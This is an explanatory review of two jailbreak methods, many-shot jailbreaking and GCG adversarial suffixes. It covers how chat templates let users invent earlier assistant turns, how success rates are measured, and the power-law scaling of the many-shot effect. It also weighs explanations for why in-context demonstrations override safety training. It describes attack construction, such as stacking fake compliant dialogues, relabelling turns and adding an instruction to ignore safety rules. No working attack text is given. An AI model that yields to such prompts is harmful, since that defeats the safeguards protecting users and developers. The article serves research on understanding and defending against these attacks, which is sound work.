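# Many-shot jailbreaking and universal adversarial suffixes: how text in the prompt overrides a language model's safety training

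## How a chat model reads its input, and what the two attacks have in common

Many-shot jailbreaking and optimised adversarial suffixes are two ways of jailbreaking a chat model, which means making it give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. A chat model is a large language model (a program that predicts text) that a developer has adapted to hold conversations. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers published the suffix attack in 2023 and the many-shot attack in 2024. Both attacks reach the model as text, and neither changes its software or its weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

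### One sequence of tokens

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes these numbers in order and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

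The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that context windows were about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models had windows of a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels.

A conversation has to fit into the same format. *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, explains how. The programmer supplies a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the developer's directions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. A chat template joins the list into a single sequence, with reserved markers called control tokens between the messages.

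In one of the guide's examples, the model's input contains a system message, "You are a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate", followed by a user message, "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" A system or user marker opens each message, and the same end marker closes both. The input ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there, and the continuation is its reply, in pirate dialect, that humans cannot eat helicopters. According to the guide, without that last marker a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

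The markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

The markers also don't prove who wrote the text between them. Another example in the guide includes an assistant message, "I'm doing great. How can I help you today?", that the programmer typed into the list. The template wraps it as it would a genuine reply, producing the same tokens. Programmers have ordinary uses for this, such as writing the first characters of an answer in a data format so that the model completes the rest. But it also means that system instructions, user text, pasted documents and invented earlier replies all reach the model through a single input channel. If a product prevents users from inventing turns, it does so in the software around the model.

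### Probabilities, training and examples

Since the model gives a probability for each next token, it also gives one for any complete answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced the suffix attack, write it as a product:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

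If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Such products become tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers take the natural logarithm and drop the minus sign. The result, here about 1.02, is called the negative log-likelihood. A lower value means the text is more likely.

Negative log-likelihood is useful for studying refusals because it shows changes that are unlikely to show up in a sample of answers. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance has a negative log-likelihood of 13.8. If an attack raises the chance to one in ten thousand, the value falls to 9.2, but a hundred sampled answers would most likely all be refusals both before and after the attack. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Anthropic's summary, uses the measure for this reason.

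Restricted behaviour is output that the developer trained the model to withhold or reserves for authorised users. The model can usually produce it before safety training begins, because models first learn to predict huge amounts of text from the internet, and Zou and colleagues point out that this text contains a good deal of objectionable material. For safety training, the developer fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a narrower task. The model either learns to imitate good answers or undergoes reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people or other models prefer.

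Safety training makes refusals likely and harmful answers unlikely, but it need not remove the ability to produce harmful answers. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a simplified model in which the probability of any text is λ times its probability under a harmful distribution plus (1 − λ) times its probability under a safe one. Safety training lowers λ, but they consider it unrealistic to expect it to reach exactly zero. The clean split into two distributions is an assumption, but it shows that an attacker would want a context in which the small harmful share counts for more.

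Contexts can have large effects of this kind because language models pick up tasks from examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists ten English words with their French translations and ends with an eleventh English word, the model will probably translate that word into French. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), researchers first demonstrated this ability, called in-context learning, in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each example, a question with its answer, is called a "shot". In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect lasts only while the examples remain in the context.

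### What an attack success rate measures

Papers on jailbreaking usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack obtains the restricted behaviour. A person or a program has to judge each answer, and the choice of judge can change the rate a lot.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. They ran GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the search method from the 2023 suffix paper, against two of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had eight automated evaluators score the same 1,040 answers. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The search used less computing power than in 2023, so these low rates don't measure the attack's strength. OpenAI's moderation tool gave a higher success rate for Llama-3 than for Llama-2 (7.7% against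 3.5%). The classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of tests, gave a lower one (1.9% against 4.4%), though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A human annotator found little difference between the two models.

This happened because the HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. One answer began by offering to explain how to build a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce. The annotator marked it as a failed attack, but a judge that only searches for phrases such as "I cannot" cannot distinguish it from a successful one. *PandaGuard* (2025) reports that this kind of phrase-matching gives consistently higher attack success rates than judges built on language models.

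Even a judge of constant overall accuracy can mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that if α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks succeed on half of all requests to each of two models, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. The measured success rates are then 60% and 46%, so the second model looks safer than the first, though attacks succeed equally often on both.

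The number of tries matters as much. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an earlier comparison in which GCG scored 31% on a Llama 2 model and a rival method scored 89%. The rival method drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, whereas GCG drew only one. A request that works once in a hundred tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). They also tested 160 published "harmful" requests on Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack, drew fifty varied answers to each, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

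That 83% is partly due to the choice of requests, some of which were mild. One asked how to use adult dating apps successfully, and the researchers found that only one of the ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the request, which could require human judgement to decide. They also allowed eight tries on one Google model but only one on ChatGPT and Claude. Anil and colleagues used an automated classifier that detects refusals, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Comparing results across years is also difficult because definitions of success have grown stricter, as *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) observes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) leaves open whether newer attacks really succeed more often or just exploit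 the judges better. Success rates are most informative within one experiment, where the judge, the requests and the number of tries stay the same.

### Reach and access

An attack text is universal if it works on many different requests to the same model, and transferable if it works on a model other than the one it was made for. A text can have either property without the other. For example, a suffix might get one open model to answer nearly every request it would otherwise refuse, but have no effect on a commercial model.

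A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change at each point of the input would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services allow access between these two levels by also reporting token probabilities. Anil and colleagues needed these probabilities to compare models and had to leave out Google DeepMind's, which did not provide them. A closed model can still be vulnerable to white-box attacks through transfer, in which an attacker does the white-box work on an open model and then sends the finished text to the closed one.

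### The two attacks

Many-shot jailbreaking fills the context with invented dialogues in which an assistant readily answers questions that the real model would refuse, and puts the attacker's own question at the end. Anil and colleagues tested up to 256 such dialogues. The attack failed on Claude 2.0 with five dialogues and worked consistently with 256, and its effect grew with the number of dialogues according to a power law. The attack requires no gradients, but it does require a long context window and, in its basic form, a programming interface that lets the caller insert earlier turns, which the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not offer at the time.

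In 2023, Wei and colleagues published the In-Context Attack, a short-context precursor to many-shot jailbreaking. They placed only a few harmful demonstrations before the request, sometimes on unrelated subjects, and reported a success rate of 81% on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Anil and colleagues used many more demonstrations, which longer context windows had only just made possible.

An optimised suffix is far shorter than a many-shot prompt. The attacker adds a few dozen tokens at most to the end of an otherwise unchanged request, and the added text often looks like gibberish. It is found with GCG, a search that swaps tokens one at a time to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing instead of refusing. The search needs gradients from a model, but not necessarily the one under attack.

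GCG builds on earlier work on simpler language systems. HotFlip, a 2017 method for fooling text classifiers, used gradients to choose which pieces of a text to swap. In 2020, AutoPrompt used a similar search to find prompts that make a language model perform classification and other tasks. Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. In 2023, before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues reported that even the best automatic search methods available could not reliably break safety-trained chat models.

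Both attacks, the long script of dialogues and the short string of gibberish, enter through the same channel as the developer's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. The article is about prompt injection, in which a third party hides commands in a document that the model will read. In a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user, but the same boundary is missing. Engineers fixed a comparable weakness in databases by separating commands from data. David C doubts that this fix is possible for language models, since for them "there is only ever 'next token'".

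Telephone networks once had this weakness too. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how callers could control the network by whistling into the phone, until a new signalling system in the 1980s moved the control commands to a separate channel.

Safety training that holds against ordinary requests still prevents a good deal of harm, since most people never assemble 256 fake dialogues or run a gradient search. Access control requires more than resistance to ordinary requests. Suppose a medical assistant's system message contains a rule to give certain dosing details only to pharmacists, and a user types that she is a pharmacist. The model receives the rule, her claim and any attack text she adds as tokens in one sequence. That sequence contains no credential, meaning evidence of her status that can be confirmed by something other than her own words. Because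 the rule takes effect only through the way the model reads text, it may not reliably control who gets the details.

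## Many-shot jailbreaking: how the effect grows with the number of demonstrations

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of their many-shot tests on Claude 2.0. The effect grew so regularly with the number of demonstrations that they could describe it with a short formula for estimating how many demonstrations an attack needs.

### How the researchers built the prompts

The researchers generated the demonstrations with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added the target question at the end, and gave Claude the whole text as one input.

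Most experiments drew the target question from the same collection as the demonstrations. When measuring success rates, the researchers used the same target questions at every prompt length. Any difference in results between, for example, 64 and 128 demonstrations therefore comes mostly from the added demonstrations rather than from easier questions.

### Results on Claude 2.0

The researchers tried the attack in three settings. For the first, the helpful-only model wrote about 10,000 malicious questions that would break the usage policies of large AI companies. A classifier built on Claude 2.0 decided whether each answer was a refusal or potentially harmful. It matched human labels on 98% of 2,000 answers.

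The second setting used yes/no questions about malign traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. An answer counted as harmful if it displayed the trait. The third used harmless questions, including one about Cantonese opera. In the demonstrations, the assistant insulted users who asked such questions, and the attack succeeded if Claude did the same.

For the malicious requests, the share of harmful answers rose as follows:

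| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All the published percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 requests per category. If so, a rate of 0.4% means one harmful answer, and prompts with eight demonstrations produced at most three harmful answers in any category.

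Anil and colleagues claim that the attack fails with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. The table supports the claim about 5 demonstrations. It gives less support to the claim about 256, because it ends at 205 demonstrations, where about six in ten of the violent or hateful requests still failed.

The word "consistently" describes the other two settings better. With more than 128 demonstrations, Claude gave the malign answer to nearly every personality question, and with 256 it insulted the user more than 90% of the time. But the insult rate had already passed 50% at around eight demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with no effect at five.

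The longest malicious prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, and the researchers saw no plateau in the rate of harmful answers. The rate was still climbing in three of the four categories in the table. In the fourth, discrimination, it rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 demonstrations, a difference of eight answers. The paper has no error bars, because the researchers used their computing resources to test more datasets instead of getting more precise numbers, so it is unclear from the table whether that category was levelling off.

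### The power law

Because nearly every answer to a short prompt is a refusal, the researchers also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers prepared in advance. A single run over a long prompt gives many of these measurements, because the model computes the probability of each answer given everything before it. The probability of the tenth answer, for example, gives the value after nine demonstrations.

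The averages followed this formula, in which n is the number of demonstrations:

−E[log P(harmful answer given n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability the model gives to the prepared answer, and E is the average over many target questions and selections of demonstrations. The left side is therefore the average negative log-likelihood of that answer.

With one demonstration, n^(−α) equals 1, so the curve starts at C + K. C is the part of that starting value that more demonstrations can reduce, and K is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of demonstrations reduces the first term by about 29%, and quadrupling it cuts the term in half.

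This relationship is called a power law. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides turns it into a straight line:

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α·log n

The line has an intercept of log C and a slope of −α. If K is above zero, the line flattens out on the right.

The researchers treat the intercept as a measure of how likely a harmful answer is without any demonstrations. But the formula is undefined at zero demonstrations, since n^(−α) grows without limit as n approaches zero. An appendix offers a "bounded" version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is also fitted to the data. This version is finite at zero demonstrations and fits the psychopathy questions well even for short prompts. The researchers acknowledge that it might fit well just because it has an extra number to adjust.

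### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With one demonstration, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer is 8, a probability of about 1 in 3,000. With two, it falls to 5.7, or about 1 in 290. The harmful answer is now ten times as likely, but sampling a hundred answers in each case would probably not reveal the increase.

The value reaches 4 with four demonstrations, 2 with sixteen and 1 with sixty-four. At 1, the harmful answer has a probability of 37%. With K at zero, the number of demonstrations needed to reach any target level L is

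n = (C/L)^(1/α)

For L = 1, this gives (8/1)² = 64 demonstrations. If C doubles to 16, the attacker needs 256. If C stays at 8 and α is halved to 0.25, the attacker needs 8⁴, or 4,096. At 250 tokens per demonstration, 64 demonstrations take up 16,000 tokens, and 4,096 take up about a million.

A floor K above zero also raises the number of demonstrations needed, because the first term then has to fall to L − K. If K is 0.5 and C and α are unchanged, the attacker needs 256 demonstrations instead of 64. If K is above 1, the curve never reaches the target.

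To block the attack at any prompt length, a developer therefore has to flatten the curve or raise its floor. Raising the intercept only makes the attacker write a longer prompt, though that may be enough if the prompt no longer fits in the context window. Anil and colleagues judged defences by this standard and found that ordinary safety training mostly raised the intercept.

### What changes the curve

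The researchers also tested harmless demonstrations, using six public question sets on subjects such as logic, general knowledge and common sense, with the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. More examples made the right answers more likely, again following power laws. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, though similar curves don't prove that the mechanism is the same. The four categories of malicious requests had similar exponents despite their very different content.

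Larger models learned faster from the demonstrations. The researchers compared models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled from "tiny" to "huge" without parameter counts, and found larger exponents in the larger ones. In the worked example, a modest increase in the exponent α, from 0.5 to 0.6, halves the number of demonstrations needed from 64 to 32. The researchers therefore expect larger models to be more vulnerable unless developers find a remedy.

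In an appendix to the same paper, however, the researchers fitted results from an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, using a formula in which model size changes only the floor, not the exponent. The formula fit well on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and on a set of school mathematics problems, but failed on the psychopathy questions. Larger models may therefore have larger exponents on some tasks but not on others.

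Formatting mainly affected the intercept. The basic attack repeats the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, so a developer could block prompts that contain many of these labels. To test whether an attacker could avoid this, the researchers swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In the insult setting, these changes shifted the intercept substantially but hardly altered the slope. They also seemed to make the attack more effective, perhaps because safety training had not covered such formats.

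The model seems to learn the new labels over the course of the prompt. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, the researchers used unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange" as labels and examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to resemble those at the real labels.

The formatting result may not extend beyond insults. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* repeated the comparison on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with made-up labels. The slope for insults stayed the same, as in the Claude experiments, but the slopes for three sets of harmful requests became flatter. The made-up labels also made the harmful answers less likely in all four sets, whereas the new formats had seemed to help the attack on Claude.

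Anil and colleagues also combined the demonstrations with an optimised suffix. With no demonstrations, the suffix made harmful answers much more likely, but it added far less in longer prompts. They suspect that the suffix's effect depended on its position in the text. Adding a simple jailbreak in ordinary language instead made the attack more effective at every length they tested.

The April 2024 preprint by Anil and colleagues and the later NeurIPS version agree on the main points: the equation, the comparison of 5 and 256 demonstrations, and the maximum of about 70,000 tokens. They differ slightly on the translation test. According to the preprint, the researchers translated the dialogues, while the conference version mentions only the labels.

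### Repeating the experiment

The NeurIPS version includes a second test of the attack, on 200 requests from HarmBench. The paper describes it as an unofficial replication attempt by an "independent part of our team", which used its own code and slightly different design choices. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0. In HarmBench's own evaluation, the most successful black-box attack on that model was PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, and it succeeded 2% of the time.

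HarmBench measured its percentage with its own classifier, while the Anthropic team used GPT-4 as the judge. When the team compared the two judges on about 200,000 answers, the judges agreed 91% of the time, and in most of the disagreements only HarmBench's classifier had marked the answer as harmful. The difference in judges is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 31%.

The test confirms that the attack worked on a public set of requests and with different code, but members of the original team ran it. Outsiders could not fully repeat the main experiments, because most of those experiments used proprietary models and data.

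*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* comes closer to an outside check because it tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model anyone can download. It again found the power law, with up to 48 demonstrations. However, one of its two authors, Nina Panickssery, had also worked on the 2024 paper.

### How far the fit can be trusted

In their abstract, Anil and colleagues claim the power law only "up to hundreds of shots". A curve that fits well over that range may still predict poorly beyond it. The invented curve from the worked example (C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0) and a second invented curve (C = 7.9, α = 0.55, K = 0.15) never differ by more than 7% from 1 to 256 demonstrations, a gap that ordinary measurement noise could hide.

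An attacker who wants the harmful answer to have a 90% probability needs a value of about 0.1. The first curve reaches that value at 6,400 demonstrations, but the second never does because it cannot fall below 0.15. Data from the first few hundred demonstrations might fit both curves equally well, so they could not show whether a much longer prompt would reach the target.

Another problem is that the formula describes the likelihood of a particular text, while a developer wants to know how often the model complies. These are nearly the same for yes/no questions, where the harmful answer is a single short word. But for the requests about regulated goods, which have long answers, the researchers' plots show negative log-likelihoods of around 500, so the probability of any one prepared answer is far smaller than one in a trillion. There are countless ways to write a harmful paragraph, and a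 model could comply every time without ever using those exact words. A floor above zero therefore does not guarantee that some refusals will remain.

The likelihood of the prepared answer can also rise while the model continues to refuse, because the model computes each token's probability as if it had already written the tokens before it. For example, demonstrations that all contain numbered lists can make the later parts of a prepared list more predictable, even though the model would still begin its own answer with a refusal.

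Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, observed this kind of gap on Llama-3.1-8B. As they added demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood fell steadily, but the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Part of the gap may arise because they always took the most likely next token, so a harmful answer whose chance rose from one in a million to one in a hundred would still never appear. Their result is compatible with the power law, but it shows that a falling negative log-likelihood doesn't necessarily mean a rising success rate.

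### Newer models

Claude 2.0 is several generations old, and Anil and colleagues wrote in their April 2024 summary that Anthropic had already put some countermeasures in place. The figures in the table are therefore best read as historical. Later tests on other models have produced less regular results.

Kim and colleagues tested eight open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 requests that the models refused when asked directly. When the prompt opened with an instruction to ignore safety rules, jailbreak success typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined, and rose again near the maximum length. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, success was lower and rose mainly near the maximum.

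They also separated the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of text length, since the two increase together in the Claude experiments. They compared prompts of the same length that contained either a few long examples or many short ones, and length mattered more than the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless question-and-answer pairs worked at least as well as harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the model is simply copying examples of harmful compliance.

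These prompts also included the instruction to ignore safety rules, so their effect can't be attributed to the filler text alone. Harmful examples worked better than harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B before it was fine-tuned, as the 2024 study would predict. Meta has reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may have made harmful examples in particular less effective.

*PANDAS* (2025) likewise found no consistent gain from additional demonstrations on open models with about 8 billion parameters. The paper suggests that small models retain less of a long text than larger ones, and that safety training on attacks of a particular length could lower the success rate at that length. If so, success could fall and then rise again as a prompt grows longer, so a model that passes a test at one length might fail at another.

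More recent closed models are harder to study in this way. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against many-shot attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured the success rate. They describe both models' token probabilities as unavailable, and without these, outside researchers can't plot the negative log-likelihood or fit the formula to it.

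*Safety Paradox* (2026) compared many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks on several models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2. It always used thirty demonstrations so that the prompt would fit into every model's context window. Testing a single length can't show how the effect grows, and thirty demonstrations may be too few to show what the attack can do. Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 4% and 18% of malicious requests at 32 demonstrations, depending on the category, and to between 39% and 73% at 205.

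## Why demonstrations in the context override safety training

Researchers have offered several explanations for many-shot jailbreaking. The model may copy a pattern from the demonstrations, or it may infer from them that the assistant in this text complies. The demonstrations may also act like fine-tuning that lasts only while they stay in the context. Much of the effect may instead come from the length of the prompt, whatever the prompt contains.

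### Copying a pattern

Chat models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each available token a weight, and the weights add up to one.

Induction heads are attention heads that continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each name is one token. A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Lovelace" is marked as following "Ada". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" attends to the token with that mark, "Lovelace", and makes it more likely to come next. Models gain most of their ability to learn from context during the phase of training when these heads form. Changing the architecture so that the heads form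 at a different time also shifts when that ability develops.

Literal copying can't explain many-shot jailbreaking, because the answer to the attacker's question appears nowhere in the prompt. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues therefore describe a toy model that copies something more abstract. Their example is a list that pairs banana with yellow, grass with green and blood with red, and ends with "sky". The toy model handles it in three stages:

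1. The early layers gather the information in each demonstration onto its last token, such as "yellow".
2. A single attention head gives each of these last tokens the same weight and averages their contents into one list of numbers.
3. The remaining layers combine the average with the final question and produce an answer.

The average stands for something like "name the colour", which is why the model can answer "blue" without having seen it. With few demonstrations, the average is noisy because it depends heavily on which examples the prompt happens to include. Its variance, the mean squared error, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. If the later layers respond smoothly, small errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, and the remaining effect is proportional to the variance:

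average success rate with n demonstrations ≈ limit + B/n

B is a constant that depends on how much the demonstrations differ and how the later layers respond to errors. For example, if the limit were 90% and B were −0.8, the success rate would be 70% with four demonstrations, 80% with eight and 85% with sixteen. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations halves the gap between the success rate and the limit, so the gap follows a power law with an exponent of 1.

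The appendix gives a second derivation of the same exponent. Attention heads place some weight on the marker that opens the text. If the marker gets as much weight as each demonstration, it has half of the total with one demonstration, a tenth with nine and a hundredth with ninety-nine, so its influence fades roughly as 1/n.

This derivation explains the shape of the curve better than the success of the attack. The limit need not be high, and B can be positive, in which case more demonstrations would reduce the success rate. The toy model also predicts an exponent of 1 for the negative log-likelihood in language models of every size, but in experiments on the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents. Anil and colleagues left tests of the mechanism to future work. They warn that if many-shot jailbreaking uses the same circuits as ordinary in-context learning, it may be hard to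 block the attack without damaging in-context learning.

### Inferring who is speaking

A model trained on text from many kinds of writers predicts better if it can infer which kind wrote the text in its context. A prompt with a hundred compliant answers to harmful requests is strong evidence that the assistant in that text complies. On this account, the demonstrations change which kind of assistant the model imitates rather than teaching it anything new about harmful subjects.

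Bayes' rule describes how such evidence should combine. The odds after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a compliant assistant against a cautious one start at 1 to 1,000, and that a compliant assistant is twice as likely as a cautious one to produce each demonstration. Ten demonstrations multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them about even.

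The probability of the compliant assistant rises abruptly around that point, from about 20% after eight demonstrations to 80% after twelve. On Claude 2.0, the rate of harmful answers to requests involving deception rose more gradually, from 18% at 32 demonstrations to 73% at 205. Averaging could explain part of this difference, since the average over requests with different starting odds would rise more smoothly than the curve for any single request.

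Once the compliant assistant is the likelier one, simple Bayesian updating also predicts a much faster change than a power law, and averaging doesn't remove this difference. The cautious assistant has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 after 20 demonstrations and about 1 in a billion after 40. The part of the negative log-likelihood that demonstrations can still reduce shrinks in proportion, so doubling the demonstrations divides it by about a million. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same doubling would cut it by only 29%.

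Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, add an efficiency coefficient to slow the updating down. For two hypotheses, their law amounts to

w(n) = r·p^(sn) / (r·p^(sn) + (1 − r)·q^(sn))

probability of the next demonstration = w(n)·p + (1 − w(n))·q

Here w(n) is the weight on the hypothesis that fits the demonstrations, and r is its starting weight, or prior. Each demonstration has probability p under that hypothesis and q under the other. The efficiency coefficient s sets how much of a full Bayesian update each demonstration produces. In the worked example, p is twice q and s is 1. If s were 0.1, the odds would become even after about 100 demonstrations instead of ten.

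The researchers first trained small models, of up to 114 million parameters, on artificial text from five random generators. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest typical error, 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the power law.

The Bayesian law's advantage largely disappeared on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families on reasoning questions, personality questions and a new many-shot dataset built from HarmBench. Average errors were 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for an S-shaped logistic curve, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, since other formulas fit equally well.

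The comparison was also a weak test of the difference in speed, because the researchers measured errors in raw probabilities. The Bayesian law and the power law disagree most on a logarithmic scale, where 99.9% and 99.9999% are far apart, but as raw probabilities those values are almost the same.

To examine safety training, they fitted the Bayesian law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The trained version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations, w(n) still rose close to its maximum. Similarly, in the Claude experiments, ordinary safety training changed the starting level of the curve more than its steepness. The result also fits Wei and colleagues' simplified model, in which safety training shrinks the harmful share of a language model's output without removing it.

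Lowering the prior gives limited protection. If safety training cut the starting odds in the worked example by a factor of a thousand, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the attacker would need only twice as many demonstrations, 20 instead of 10.

Further training can change more than the model's priors, however. In the artificial-text experiments, small amounts of fine-tuning mainly changed the priors, but larger amounts also weakened the model's ability to reproduce the unwanted kinds of text. A method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers altered more of what the model had learned, including its ability to produce the text it was supposed to favour. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction training may change only the priors of real models because it uses far less computing power than the original training.

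Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) conclude from a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that training which weakens an undesired behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. Anil and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, if a model performs Bayesian inference over its context, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of.

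In the worked example, repeated doubling can overcome any starting odds above zero, but not odds of zero. The attacker also needs demonstrations that keep raising the odds of a compliant assistant, because demonstrations equally likely under both hypotheses would leave the odds unchanged.

The theorem shows that such a prompt exists, but not that it fits in a context window or that an attacker can find it. Applying the theorem to real models also assumes that they are Bayesian, which is uncertain. The theorem is therefore a reason not to treat a low rate of harmful answers as a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how a particular model will behave.

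### Temporary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers would make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues argue that putting the same questions and answers in a prompt has an equivalent effect, although the weights stay the same. They support this with a measurement of the model's activations and a mathematical argument.

They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token. They plotted the results in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. They took these directions from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations, so the plot shows whether the request's activations look more like those of harmful prompts or harmless ones.

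With one demonstration, the request's activations lay among those of other harmful prompts. With 2, 4 and 8, they lay progressively closer to the harmless side, where they formed a separate cluster at 16. The researchers conclude that each demonstration pushes the activations a little further in the same direction.

The mathematical argument starts from gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, in which each example changes the weights slightly to make its answer more likely. These weight changes also shift the activations for other prompts. For small steps, the shifts from N examples add up approximately as

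shift ≈ −(η/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where η sets the size of the step and each g is one example's effect on the activations for the target request. To connect this with reading a prompt, the researchers draw on earlier work that rewrites the effect of context on a transformer layer as a series of small changes to the layer's weights.

Chen and colleagues call this calculation a proof, but they assume part of what they need to show. They define the shifted activations as those a gradient step would produce, then calculate them. This describes the effect of fine-tuning but doesn't establish that reading demonstrations has the same effect. The formula also divides by N, so sixteen similar demonstrations would shift the activations no further than one, unless η grew with the number of demonstrations. But the measured shift kept growing as demonstrations were added.

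The measurements don't settle the question either. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the same demonstrations to check whether its activations moved the same way. Nor did they repeat the plot with harmless demonstrations or with neutral text of the same length, which might also have made the activations drift. A model that had inferred it was continuing a compliant assistant could plausibly show the same drift, so the plot doesn't favour fine-tuning over the Bayesian account. The researchers acknowledge that their approximation leaves out details of the architecture, token selection and the training of particular models.

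### Length without harmful demonstrations

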